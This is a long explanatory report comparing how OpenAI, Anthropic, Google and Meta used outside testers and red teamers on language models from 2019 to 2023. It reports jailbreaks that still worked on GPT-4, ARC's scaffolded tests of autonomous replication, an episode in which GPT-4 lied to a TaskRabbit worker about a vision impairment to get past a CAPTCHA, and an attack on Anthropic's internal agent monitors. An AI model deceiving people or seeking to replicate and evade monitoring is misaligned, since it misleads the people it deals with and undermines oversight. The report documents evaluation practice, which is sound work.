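# External testing of AI models at Google and Meta before 2024, compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

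## What external testing means and what the four developers released

In external testing, people who are not the developer's employees examine an AI model before or around its release. Four American companies that build large language models handled this differently between 2019 and 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, invited outside specialists to examine their models, and by early 2023 both had also let an outside organisation run its own tests. Google relied on internal review for its language models LaMDA and PaLM and its chatbot Bard, and began working with independent outside groups in 2023, for Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, included contract workers and vendors in the teams that tested Llama 2 before it released the model for download.

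The size of those differences depends partly on what counts as external and on which form of a language model is tested, since a model goes through several forms before it reaches the public.

### From training to release

A large language model is a program that continues text. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), the post that opened Google's Bard to the public, describes such a model as a prediction engine that responds to a prompt by selecting one word at a time from those likely to come next, not always the most probable one.

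This ability comes from pre-training, in which the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and keeps adjusting the numbers inside it so that it gets better at guessing the next word. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The adjusted numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Developers also save copies of the model at different points during development, called checkpoints.

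A pre-trained model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, trains it to converse. People write good answers or rate the model's attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's weights towards what they prefer. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model it had trained to follow instructions. Models also learn to refuse some requests during fine-tuning. The developer may then add a safety filter, a separate component that blocks harmful inputs or outputs.

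A developer can give outside testers the model at any of these points. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) discusses the tradeoffs. A checkpoint without safeguards can reveal the model's underlying capabilities, but it is awkward to use, and the findings may be obsolete once the developer has improved the model or added protections. A later version with filters is closer to what the public will get, though it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that operate after launch. Knowing that outsiders tested GPT-4 is therefore of limited use without knowing which version they tested.

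Developers release the finished model in one of three main ways. In a hosted product such as ChatGPT, the model stays on the company's servers and people type into a web page or an app. An application programming interface (API) also keeps the model on the company's servers, but lets other people's software send it text and receive text back. Both normally give black-box access, which means users can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for others to download.

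These routes differ most in how much the developer can do after release. OpenAI (2020) gave some commercial reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API, but also said that it could not foresee every use of the model and wanted to be able to adjust access if harmful uses appeared. It reviewed customers' applications before they went live and reserved the right to cut them off. A developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that downloading also makes it easier for users to weaken or disable safety controls such as content filters, but gives researchers much better conditions for studying the model.

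Solaiman divides model release into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. A fully open release includes components such as the training data as well as the weights. Staged release describes when people get access more than how they get it. The developer widens access step by step and watches for problems between steps. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) points out that auditors or expert testers can get access at an early step, before the general public.

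### Four degrees of "external"

Much external testing is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. Outsiders can do this on very different terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public. They are writing about the industry in 2026, but two of these points, who decides what gets assessed and who controls what becomes public, work well enough for classifying the outside testers of 2019 to 2023.

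Early users are the external testers most like ordinary customers. Google calls them trusted testers, meaning people outside the company who get early access to a product and send feedback. Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, announced on 6 February 2023 that such a group would get Bard, about six weeks before the public did. Bloomberg News' *Google releases ChatGPT rival AI 'Bard' to early testers* (2023) quoted his promise to combine their feedback with Google's internal testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes a few months of closed trials with companies such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. Early users choose what to try the product on, but most are not looking for harm, and they write no report. The company receives their comments and decides whether to act on them and whether to mention them. Dogfooding, in which employees use their own company's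 unreleased product to find faults, is similar but counts as internal testing.

A contracted tester is an outside worker or vendor whom the developer pays to test to its instructions. The developer sets the questions and keeps the results. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) reserves "external oversight" for third parties without direct employment or contractual ties to the company under examination, and notes that a hired consultant may not qualify because of the pay. A wider definition is useful because it includes contract workers, but their involvement should not be mistaken for independence. Pay alone is a poor criterion for deciding who counts as external, since Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair compensation for red teamers in general. The amount of control testers have over the testing matters more.

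Specialists invited for their knowledge of a subject, such as chemistry, law or a region's politics, have some influence over what is tested. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's internal teams usually make the first decisions about what to test, because they have seen the early results, and the specialists then refine or broaden the list. In exploratory work, the specialists get open-ended instructions and test as they see fit. OpenAI still writes those instructions, supplies the interface and usually prescribes a format for the findings, with the prompt, the model's output, the category of harm, a risk rating and notes on how the tester arrived at the rating. The company then decides which examples break its policies. It has published details of the testing in system cards, which are developers' accounts of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues list independent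 assessment among the benefits of this testing, and a specialist's judgement may well be independent, but OpenAI writes the published account.

An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that designs its own tests and writes its own report. Such evaluators typically run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause large-scale harm, for instance with weapons or cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a demanding standard: evaluators should be able to define their own metrics instead of merely validating an approach the company has picked, and they should have to disclose financial relationships. Even so, they depend on the company for access. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a company that volunteers access can still restrict reporting, and that one that commissions and pays for the work can create a conflict of interest.

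Independence is also separate from access. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) treats the auditor's relation to the development team and the auditor's level of insight as two dimensions. An independent group with black-box access may see much less than a contractor who works in the developer's offices.

Papers define these labels differently. *Outsider Oversight* defines a second-party audit as one conducted by a contractual counterparty or someone the counterparty hires. *Pragmatic auditing* uses the same term for an audit by a different team within the same organisation, which would make it internal. The date a company's external work began also depends on the label. Ahmad and colleagues date OpenAI's external red teaming from the image generator DALL-E 2, in 2022, but in 2019 OpenAI had already arranged for four research organisations to analyse the largest version of GPT-2 before its release.

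### The releases, 2019 to 2023

For LaMDA and PaLM, which Google made known without opening them to the public, the date in the table is that of the announcement.

| Date | Developer | Model or product | Release route |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to November 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | Weights, in four stages from the smallest version to the largest |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | API, in private beta |
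| May 2021 | Google | LaMDA | Announcement only |
| April 2022 | Google | PaLM | Research paper only |
| April 2022 | OpenAI | DALL-E 2 | Hosted product for selected users; no waitlist from September 2022 |
| May 2022 | Meta | OPT | Weights; the largest version on request |
| November 2022 | Meta | Galactica | Weights and a public web demonstration |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Hosted product |
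| February 2023 | Meta | LLaMA | Weights, on request, for researchers |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Hosted product; API with a waitlist |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | Claude | Hosted product and API |
| March 2023 | Google | Bard | Hosted product, after trusted testers in February |
| May 2023 | Google | PaLM 2 | Inside Bard and other products; API |
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2 | Hosted product and API |
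| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | Weights, for download under a licence |
| December 2023 | Google | Gemini | Inside Bard; API |

GPT-2 is the one case in which a developer held back a model and then published all of it. OpenAI withheld the full version over concerns about malicious use until 5 November 2019, the date of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). After that, the large companies mostly restricted access to their models. In her survey of systems from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman found that closed and limited access became more common for language models after GPT-2. Google and DeepMind, both part of Alphabet, accounted for the most closed systems, while OpenAI most often restricted access without closing it. She gives Meta's OPT as her example of a large company releasing a downloadable model.

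Google broke with its earlier pattern in 2023, when it opened Bard to sign-ups in the United States and Britain on 21 March. GPT-4 and Claude had both come out a week earlier, on 14 March; Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the OpenAI launch that day.

Matching tests to releases is complicated because ChatGPT and Bard are products, and a company can change the model inside a product. Bard began with a lightweight version of LaMDA, moved to PaLM 2 within months and took on a version of Gemini in December. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) distinguishes the release of a model from the deployment of a system, though the two often happen together. A laboratory test of LaMDA does not test Bard, which adds an interface and a limit on the length of a conversation.

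The other complication is that a release can be gradual. DALL-E 2 went first to 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). From May 2022 the company added up to 1,000 people a week, and in July it began inviting a million from the waitlist, as it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). Any of these stages could reasonably count as the release, and the choice determines whether a given tester had access "before release". With ChatGPT, testing and release are even harder to separate, because OpenAI opened it to the whole public as a research preview with the stated aim of collecting feedback.

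### The record and its gaps

Most public information about this testing comes from the developers' own research papers, system cards and launch posts. The companies choose what to include, and they also make ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's timeline for DALL-E 2 puts the start of the preview in March 2022, but OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), dated 18 May, puts it in April. OpenAI's timeline for GPT-2 puts the announcement in January 2019, but the announcement is dated 14 February. An error of a month matters mainly when the question is whether outsiders became involved before or after a launch.

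Journalists report some of what companies leave out, including details that seldom appear in launch posts. An account that Willison (2023) quoted on his weblog describes the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as so low-key that many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had happened. But journalists depend on what insiders are willing to tell them, and they tend to cover dramatic episodes before routine ones, so a competent, uneventful round of external testing could easily go unreported.

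Scorecards, in which outside researchers grade developers on a common list of questions, make companies easier to compare. But when the researchers work from published documents, the scores measure only what the companies disclosed.

A company may leave a test out of its report because of a confidentiality agreement, or because nobody thought it worth including, so a model may have had outside testers even if its paper names none. A model with a sixty-page system card will therefore look more thoroughly tested than one with a two-page blog post, even if the testing was much the same.

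## How OpenAI and Anthropic used outside testers from 2019 to 2023

The access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside testers varied widely. Research groups that studied GPT-2 in 2019 could get a copy of the model and train it further. A few years later, the independent evaluator ARC Evals had only black-box access when it examined GPT-4 before its release.

### GPT-2's research partners

Four research organisations studied GPT-2 under a legal agreement with OpenAI during the nine months in which the company held back the model's largest version (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019). Cornell University examined how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism looked at what extremists could do with GPT-2. The University of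 Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how well statistical methods can detect text from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on a particular subject. OpenAI gave its partners the model itself, a secure interface for generating text with the larger versions, or both.

The Middlebury researchers collected extremist writing of four kinds (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and fine-tuned GPT-2 on each collection. They then checked whether the output matched the ideology of the source, using indirect measures such as each model's most distinctive words because ideology is hard to score. GPT-2 learned to reproduce the ideologies fairly quickly. Fine-tuning also made its text harder to detect. GROVER, a language model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence that can also detect machine-written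 text, missed most of what the fine-tuned models wrote. But it almost never flagged human writing as machine-written, so an account would be suspicious if GROVER flagged even one or two per cent of its posts.

At Cornell, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its first paragraphs and asked people whether the results were credible. They tested versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. When the researchers picked out the most readable samples, people found those from the 355-million version credible about 66 per cent of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was around 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real article. A follow-up study, which used an automated process instead of hand-picked samples, found that the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774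 million. This was useful to OpenAI, which had released the 774-million version in August 2019 and was deciding that autumn whether to release the largest one. Its reasons for doing so included what it had learned from its partners and the minimal evidence of misuse so far.

OpenAI also published a generic version of the partnership agreement. A partner could use the model only for purposes agreed in advance and could not pass it to anyone else. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and deliver a written report at the end. It had to send OpenAI the manuscript of any paper thirty days before submitting it, and could publish only with written approval, which OpenAI could refuse on safety grounds alone. The partner's liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

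These groups had more freedom than most later testers because they designed their own experiments, but they were not fully independent. OpenAI could block a paper, and researchers from Cornell and Middlebury co-wrote OpenAI's own report on the release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors may believe they will lose early access if they share unflattering outputs, even if no contract says so. It proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access in a staged release. In the case of GPT-2, OpenAI published Middlebury's results as an appendix even though they were unflattering.

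### DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT

OpenAI's next documented group of outside testers examined DALL·E 2, its image generator. In February 2022, before the model's release, the company invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in it, according to a press article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. The article also says that an attempt to filter out some material biased the model, which then generated fewer images of women in general. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, said that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias and that much of the work was telling users about the remaining limitations.

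OpenAI went ahead with a limited preview in April and kept changing the system while people used it. By 18 May early users had created more than three million images, and OpenAI had improved its text filters. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique, also introduced during the preview, that addressed part of the bias problem. It applies to prompts such as "firefighter", which mention a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique in place. OpenAI credits the preview as a whole with improving its understanding of the system, so it is hard to separate what the 23 researchers contributed from what the much larger group of early users did.

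The evidence that outsiders tested ChatGPT, which followed in November 2022, is weaker still. In the post announcing its *Red Teaming Network* (2023), OpenAI cited DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 as examples of its past work with external experts, but not ChatGPT. These were only examples, so outsiders may still have tested ChatGPT before launch. But the external testing that OpenAI documented from that autumn was of GPT-4, a stronger model that it released in March 2023. It had been recruiting experts for that work since August 2022.

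### The experts who tested GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. The system card at the end of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the testing done in between, in which more than 50 experts took part. OpenAI thanks 41 testers by name and adds that their participation is not an endorsement of its deployment plans.

OpenAI chose subjects where earlier models had caused concern or users were showing more interest. It then approached people with research or industry experience in those subjects, which included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI acknowledged that this method produced a biased group of testers, who were mostly highly educated or experienced in industry and typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It expected their backgrounds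 to affect how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also thought its approach favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

The experts tested several versions of the model. GPT-4-early could follow instructions but had minimal safety measures. Later versions had safeguards in development and led to GPT-4-launch, the version OpenAI released. OpenAI did not focus on the raw pre-trained model because the experts had found it difficult to get the relevant behaviour from it. For GPT-4-launch, the GPT-4 System Card mentions internal adversarial testing on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. The experts' findings are therefore better evidence of what GPT-4 could do without its safeguards than of how well the final safeguards worked.

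Some of the most careful tests concerned nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Red teamers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. The red teamers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its answers tended to be vague or wrong when they asked for instructions with many steps. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone would not enable anyone to build such a weapon, but that it could make hard-to-find public information much easier to gather. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for this purpose.

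One tester, a chemist, connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a tool that checks whether suppliers sell a compound. GPT-4 used these tools to find alternatives to a harmless leukaemia drug that were for sale. OpenAI noted that the same procedure could also search for substitutes for dangerous compounds. The tester then tried to order one of the alternatives. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, and it was unclear why.

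The cybersecurity results were more reassuring. Outside experts under contract to OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It could write realistic phishing messages when given background information about the target, but was bad at finding targets. In disinformation tests, it appeared able to rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor.

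OpenAI included prompts from the red teamers in the data it used to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. The experts' evaluations also helped it decide which automated tests to build and see which safeguards were working. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than its previous model, GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence of how much the outside experts contributed, because GPT-3.5 is a different model and the refusal training also used prompts from ordinary users, model-generated prompts and ratings from paid labellers. The safeguards still failed in some cases. When someone asked GPT-4-launch to express hatred of Jews in a form that Twitter would not remove, it produced a milder version. OpenAI also published examples of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) that still worked.

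OpenAI also recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests to consider whether the way it launched GPT-4 might speed up a race between AI companies. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it more quietly would each reduce that risk. The testers and forecasters could only advise OpenAI, which pointed to the six months it had already spent on safety work and released the model in March 2023.

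In September 2023 OpenAI replaced much of this case-by-case recruitment with a standing pool of testers, the Red Teaming Network. Anyone could apply until 1 December, and OpenAI would call on members for projects at different stages of a model's development. Members could contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Selection criteria included relevant expertise, no conflicts of interest and fluency in more than one language. OpenAI also gave priority to geographic diversity, which addresses one weakness of the GPT-4 group. OpenAI would pay members, who would work under a non-disclosure agreement. It called the network a complement to third-party audits, which is a fair description because OpenAI still chose the testers for each project and controlled when the findings became public.

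### ARC's test for autonomous replication

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a much narrower question about GPT-4, which was whether the model could make money, obtain computing power, set up copies of itself and keep going when something went wrong, all without human help. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, which later became METR, calls this autonomous replication and adaptation. The definition in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) does not require the system to steal its own weights, so that the threshold would still be meaningful if the weights had already leaked to criminals.

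Beth Barnes, who led the team and had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, explained this focus in the interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* (Barnes, 2023). She argued that most technologies do limited damage because a person has to decide to use them, whereas a power-seeking system that can act on its own has no such limit.

OpenAI gave ARC early access to several versions of GPT-4 as part of its expert red teaming. ARC could not fine-tune any of them and did not have access to the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer text and was better at solving problems in some cases. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions in ARC's tests.

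A language model only produces text, so ARC put it inside a scaffolding program that gave it a goal and a list of available actions. When the model wrote a command, the program ran it on a computer and added the result to the text the model saw next. The model could also write out its reasoning and hand subtasks to copies of itself. ARC had no good way of giving GPT-4 a web browser, so the model wrote what it wanted to click on and a person clicked it. Barnes thought this would make little difference to the conclusions because working browsing tools were about to appear. In some tests, people also picked the most promising of several outputs or corrected particular mistakes. This made up for some of what fine-tuning might have achieved and helped ARC judge whether a failure was superficial.

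In the best-known episode from these tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit for help getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. In the reasoning that ARC had prompted it to produce, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exchange shows that GPT-4 could produce a lie that helped with a task. Since a person was doing the browsing, it does not show that the model could have reached TaskRabbit and carried out the whole exchange unaided.

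ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. The GPT-4 system card cautions that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

ARC Evals supplied the first of these in its own report later in 2023, after GPT-4 was public. Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, each a language model with a scaffolding program. Two used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released on 14 March, one used a pre-release version, and one used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. Each agent attempted 12 tasks. The easy tasks included finding a password on a computer. The hardest included a phishing attack on a particular student, who had agreed to take part, and fine-tuning another language model to handle longer text.

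All four agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but got stuck on complications. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the target. It also refused to continue ten times, in about 6 per cent of its actions, and each time the human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to go on. The researchers did this because they were testing what the models could do, and did not want refusals to be mistaken for inability.

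Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of replicating in the real world, because they failed tasks that the researchers considered much easier. The argument is reasonable for these agents but weaker for the underlying models, since somebody else could get further with the same model by fine-tuning it or building better scaffolding. ARC Evals' summary of the results, *ARC Evals new report*, adds that a developer's fine-tuning could make a model significantly better at these tasks even if the fine-tuning was for another purpose. The researchers also said that, without further tests during training, their tests did not give good assurance about the next generation of models, which they took to mean models with roughly a hundred times more effective computing power.

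ARC was much closer to an independent evaluator than the GPT-4 experts were. It chose its own question, designed the tasks, published its own results and decided what to withhold. *Managing risks of our own work* explains that ARC Evals removed complete transcripts and some details from its report after Auto-GPT's creator said that a description of ARC's tests in the GPT-4 system card had inspired him. Auto-GPT was a popular program for making language models act autonomously. But ARC depended on OpenAI for access, and the resulting lack of fine-tuning was among the most important limits on its result.

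### Anthropic's crowdworkers and biosecurity specialists

ARC Evals also had a public partnership with Anthropic, but Anthropic's earliest large red-teaming study used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes the 38,961 attacks collected from them, or attempts to make a model produce something harmful.

The study covered models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types:

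- a plain language model
- the same kind of model with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless
- a model with rejection sampling, in which the system generates several answers and a second model helps to choose which of them to show
- a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and harmless with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of fine-tuning based on people's ratings of its answers

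The last type became harder to attack as it got larger, so the training seemed to work better on bigger models. Size made no clear difference for the other three. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler responses that were unethical but not violent. Anthropic released all the attacks for other researchers to study, along with a detailed account of its instructions to the crowdworkers and its statistical methods.

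These were research models, and the study came out about six months before Claude, so it was not a final check on a product in the way some of the GPT-4 testing was. Unlike ARC, the testers were contractors who worked to Anthropic's instructions. Anthropic's early practice partly resembles Meta's use of contract workers for Llama 2, but Anthropic, unlike Meta, published the raw attacks, so outsiders could at least check its analysis.

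Crowdworkers are also of limited use in testing for some dangers. A person without scientific training may get a model to describe how to make a biological weapon, but cannot tell whether the description would work. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how the company spent more than 150 hours over six months working with biosecurity experts. Anthropic and the experts first worked out what information would be dangerous, how somebody would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. The experts then learned to question and jailbreak the model, and Anthropic developed quantitative tests of its abilities. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that the company applies to its public products.

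The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. This was rare in most of the areas studied but not in others, and there were signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic thought the effect on a bad actor was probably small at the time but growing fast, and worried that without safeguards the risk could become real within two to three years. It also found that simple changes in training reduced harmful answers, and that filters could make it harder for an attacker to obtain the long chain of correct information they would need. Anthropic had put both measures in place in its public model by the time it published the post on 26 July 2023.

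Anthropic kept the details secret because they could help an attacker. The post does not give success rates, the experts' names or the version of the model they tested. This precaution is sensible, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of both the danger and the improvement. Anthropic argued that new, impartial third parties should carry out these national-security tests in future.

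### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

Both companies still use outside specialists and now also open some of their own safety work to evaluators. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes work with biodefence experts and small controlled studies of weapons-related tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. In one study, novices with access to the model did somewhat better than those without, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In October 2025, METR, formerly ARC Evals, examined OpenAI's methodology for its open-weight model gpt-oss and published a review of a pilot report in which Anthropic had assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR reviewed the corresponding report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company,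 and found several new vulnerabilities.

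## How Google reviewed LaMDA, PaLM and Bard internally

Google had a formal review process for AI before OpenAI announced GPT-2, but its own employees ran the process almost entirely. The company published its AI Principles in June 2018 and had completed more than 100 reviews under them by the end of that year. It later reviewed LaMDA and Bard in the same way. The process stopped or delayed some projects, but Google released Bard in March 2023 even though members of the review team thought it was not ready.

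### The AI Principles review

The principles set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of application that Google said it would not pursue. Weapons were on that list, and so was surveillance that violates international norms. Google kept the principles general on purpose, so somebody had to work out what they meant for each project. Three groups shared this job:

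- a responsible innovation team, which included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, made the first assessment
- senior experts from across Alphabet advised on the technology and its uses
- a council of senior executives took the most difficult cases, including decisions that affected several products

According to Google's one-page outline *The AI Principles Review Process*, any team could bring a project into review by asking for advice, and the reviewers also looked for projects in a pipeline of new research papers and product ideas. They identified the principles that applied, estimated the scale of possible benefits and harms, and consulted colleagues who specialised in privacy, security or fairness. They used earlier decisions as precedents. The reviewers could recommend tests or changes, or decide that Google should not pursue the application. Decisions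 that might affect several products went to the council. The reviewers consulted outside advisers, such as human rights experts, only if they thought it necessary.

According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, reviewers calculated risk by multiplying the size of a harm by its likelihood and frequency. They also considered the harm of not launching, such as when a medical tool might help patients. The central team conducted hundreds of reviews in 2022. Most projects got approval on condition that the product team followed the reviewers' suggestions.

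For example, the review process held back Imagen, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Reviewers saw so many risks in pictures of people, from deepfakes to stereotypes, that Google blocked such pictures even in internal tests. Employees who tried the model were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could draw people. The researchers then generated 20,000 faces and checked whether an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. The classifier worked well, so they allowed pictures of people as long as no photorealistic face appeared. But Imagen still tended to give people lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it drew different professions, and Google decided not to release it.

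Google made that decision after what it called small-scale internal assessments. OpenAI, by contrast, had brought in outside researchers for DALL·E 2 that year. Google saw some value in outside auditing and was exploring how to allow it without giving everyone unrestricted access.

Whether a product was reviewed at all depended partly on the team building it. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal's reprint of Bloomberg's April 2023 article). The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and research in delicate areas such as biometrics or children. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* likewise describes a review before launch as something a team "can request". This was a weakness because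 a team in a hurry had little reason to request one, although reviewers also searched the pipeline themselves and may have caught some projects that nobody submitted.

Formally, the reviewers could stop a single product themselves. But senior executives would more likely have made the decision about a chatbot that was built on one of Google's main language models and closely connected to its plans for search.

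In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, said would complement the internal process (AIwire's *Google Brings in Outside AI Advisors* (2019)). Google dissolved the council 10 days after forming it (TechRadar's *Google dissolves AI ethics council*). The council's job was to consider general questions such as bias and facial recognition, so it might not have tested any models even if it had survived.

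The internal process also depended on employees feeling free to object. Google pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute about fairness in its AI research. More than a dozen current and former employees described their departures to Bloomberg as a turning point. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) mentions only that "a prominent researcher left" and that the company then changed its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent. One former employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged work on fairness so much that it affected the employee's performance review.

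### The volunteers and crowdworkers who tested LaMDA

The safety work on LaMDA began with a list of rules for its answers. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) divided the rules into three areas: harmful content and advice, unjust treatment of social groups, and misinformation. One group of people then talked to the model, and another judged whether its answers broke the rules.

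LaMDA was tested by 106 volunteers, who seem to have been Google employees, and 20 paid crowdworkers. Some volunteers took part several times and Google counted them again each time, so there were fewer than 106 people in that group. Each conversation lasted five to ten exchanges and was ordinary, on a sensitive topic, or adversarial. LaMDA had no active safety filters during this work. In the adversarial conversations, participants had to try at every turn to provoke an unsafe answer, and to mark any such answer with a thumbs-down. If ten exchanges produced nothing unsafe, they ended the conversation and moved on.

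The 116 raters, by contrast, were all crowdworkers supplied by a vendor in the United States. Three raters judged each answer, which counted as safe if, for each rule, at least two of them saw no violation. The raters found 41,810 of 48,348 answers safe, so about 14 per cent were unsafe. This rate does not represent ordinary use, because many of the participants were trying to get unsafe answers.

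Google used these ratings to train LaMDA to predict whether people would consider an answer safe. The model could then generate several candidate answers, discard those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and choose the best of the rest. When someone asked how to get rid of homeless people, the version without this training suggested sending them to war, while the trained version replied that you can't just get rid of them, and that you could always offer to help. Without the training, making the model larger did little to improve its safety. Even with the training, LaMDA scored well below crowdworkers who had written answers to the same prompts.

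Thoppilan and colleagues measured these scores on 1,458 turns of conversation set aside from the same adversarial collection. The test therefore showed mainly whether LaMDA had learned to avoid the kinds of problems that participants had thought to provoke. The researchers acknowledged that most participants found common problems and missed rarer ones, and recommended continuous testing by a larger and more diverse group. Because conversations were limited to ten exchanges, participants were also unlikely to find problems that appear only in long conversations.

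The choice of people also mattered. All the participants were in the United States, and the rules reflected American society. Among those who talked to LaMDA, 91 per cent had a university or college degree. OpenAI later acknowledged a similar bias among its GPT-4 experts. The raters were more varied, but the majority decided, so an answer would count as safe if only one rater in three recognised an insult to a particular group. Thoppilan and colleagues did not examine patterns of disagreement among the raters.

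LaMDA's testers also did not look for the kind of danger that the specialists looked for in GPT-4. The rules prohibited explicit instructions for harmful activities, but the researchers left malicious uses of the model and its potential to manipulate people for future work. Most crowdworkers would have lacked the scientific training to judge the most dangerous of those uses.

Under the broad definition, this testing was partly external because it used the vendor's crowdworkers. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, they were contracted testers, but Google mostly had them judge answers rather than write attacks. Anthropic published the attacks its crowdworkers wrote, whereas Google told participants that it would not release the data outside the company, so outsiders had little way to check Google's scores.

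### The AI Test Kitchen and Blake Lemoine

On 25 August 2022, more than a year after announcing LaMDA, Google began to let members of the public try it through the AI Test Kitchen, an app for its experimental models. Google rolled the app out to small groups of people in the United States who had requested access (SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022)). The app offered demonstrations with limited purposes. In one, the user named a goal and LaMDA broke it into smaller tasks. Another was an open-ended chat about dogs, and 9to5Google reported that Google had added techniques to keep such conversations on topic.

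Google had been testing LaMDA internally for a year by then, and had recently run further rounds of adversarial testing. It described the testers as product experts who deliberately stress-test a system, which suggests they were employees, though Google did not say so. The testers found subtler problems than before. LaMDA could misunderstand the intent behind certain terms and sometimes failed to answer when people used them, because it had trouble telling harmless prompts from hostile ones. It could also stereotype people by gender or cultural background (Google's *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*). The first finding is useful because a filter that blocks too much can be unfair, and a tester who looks only for offensive output might miss this.

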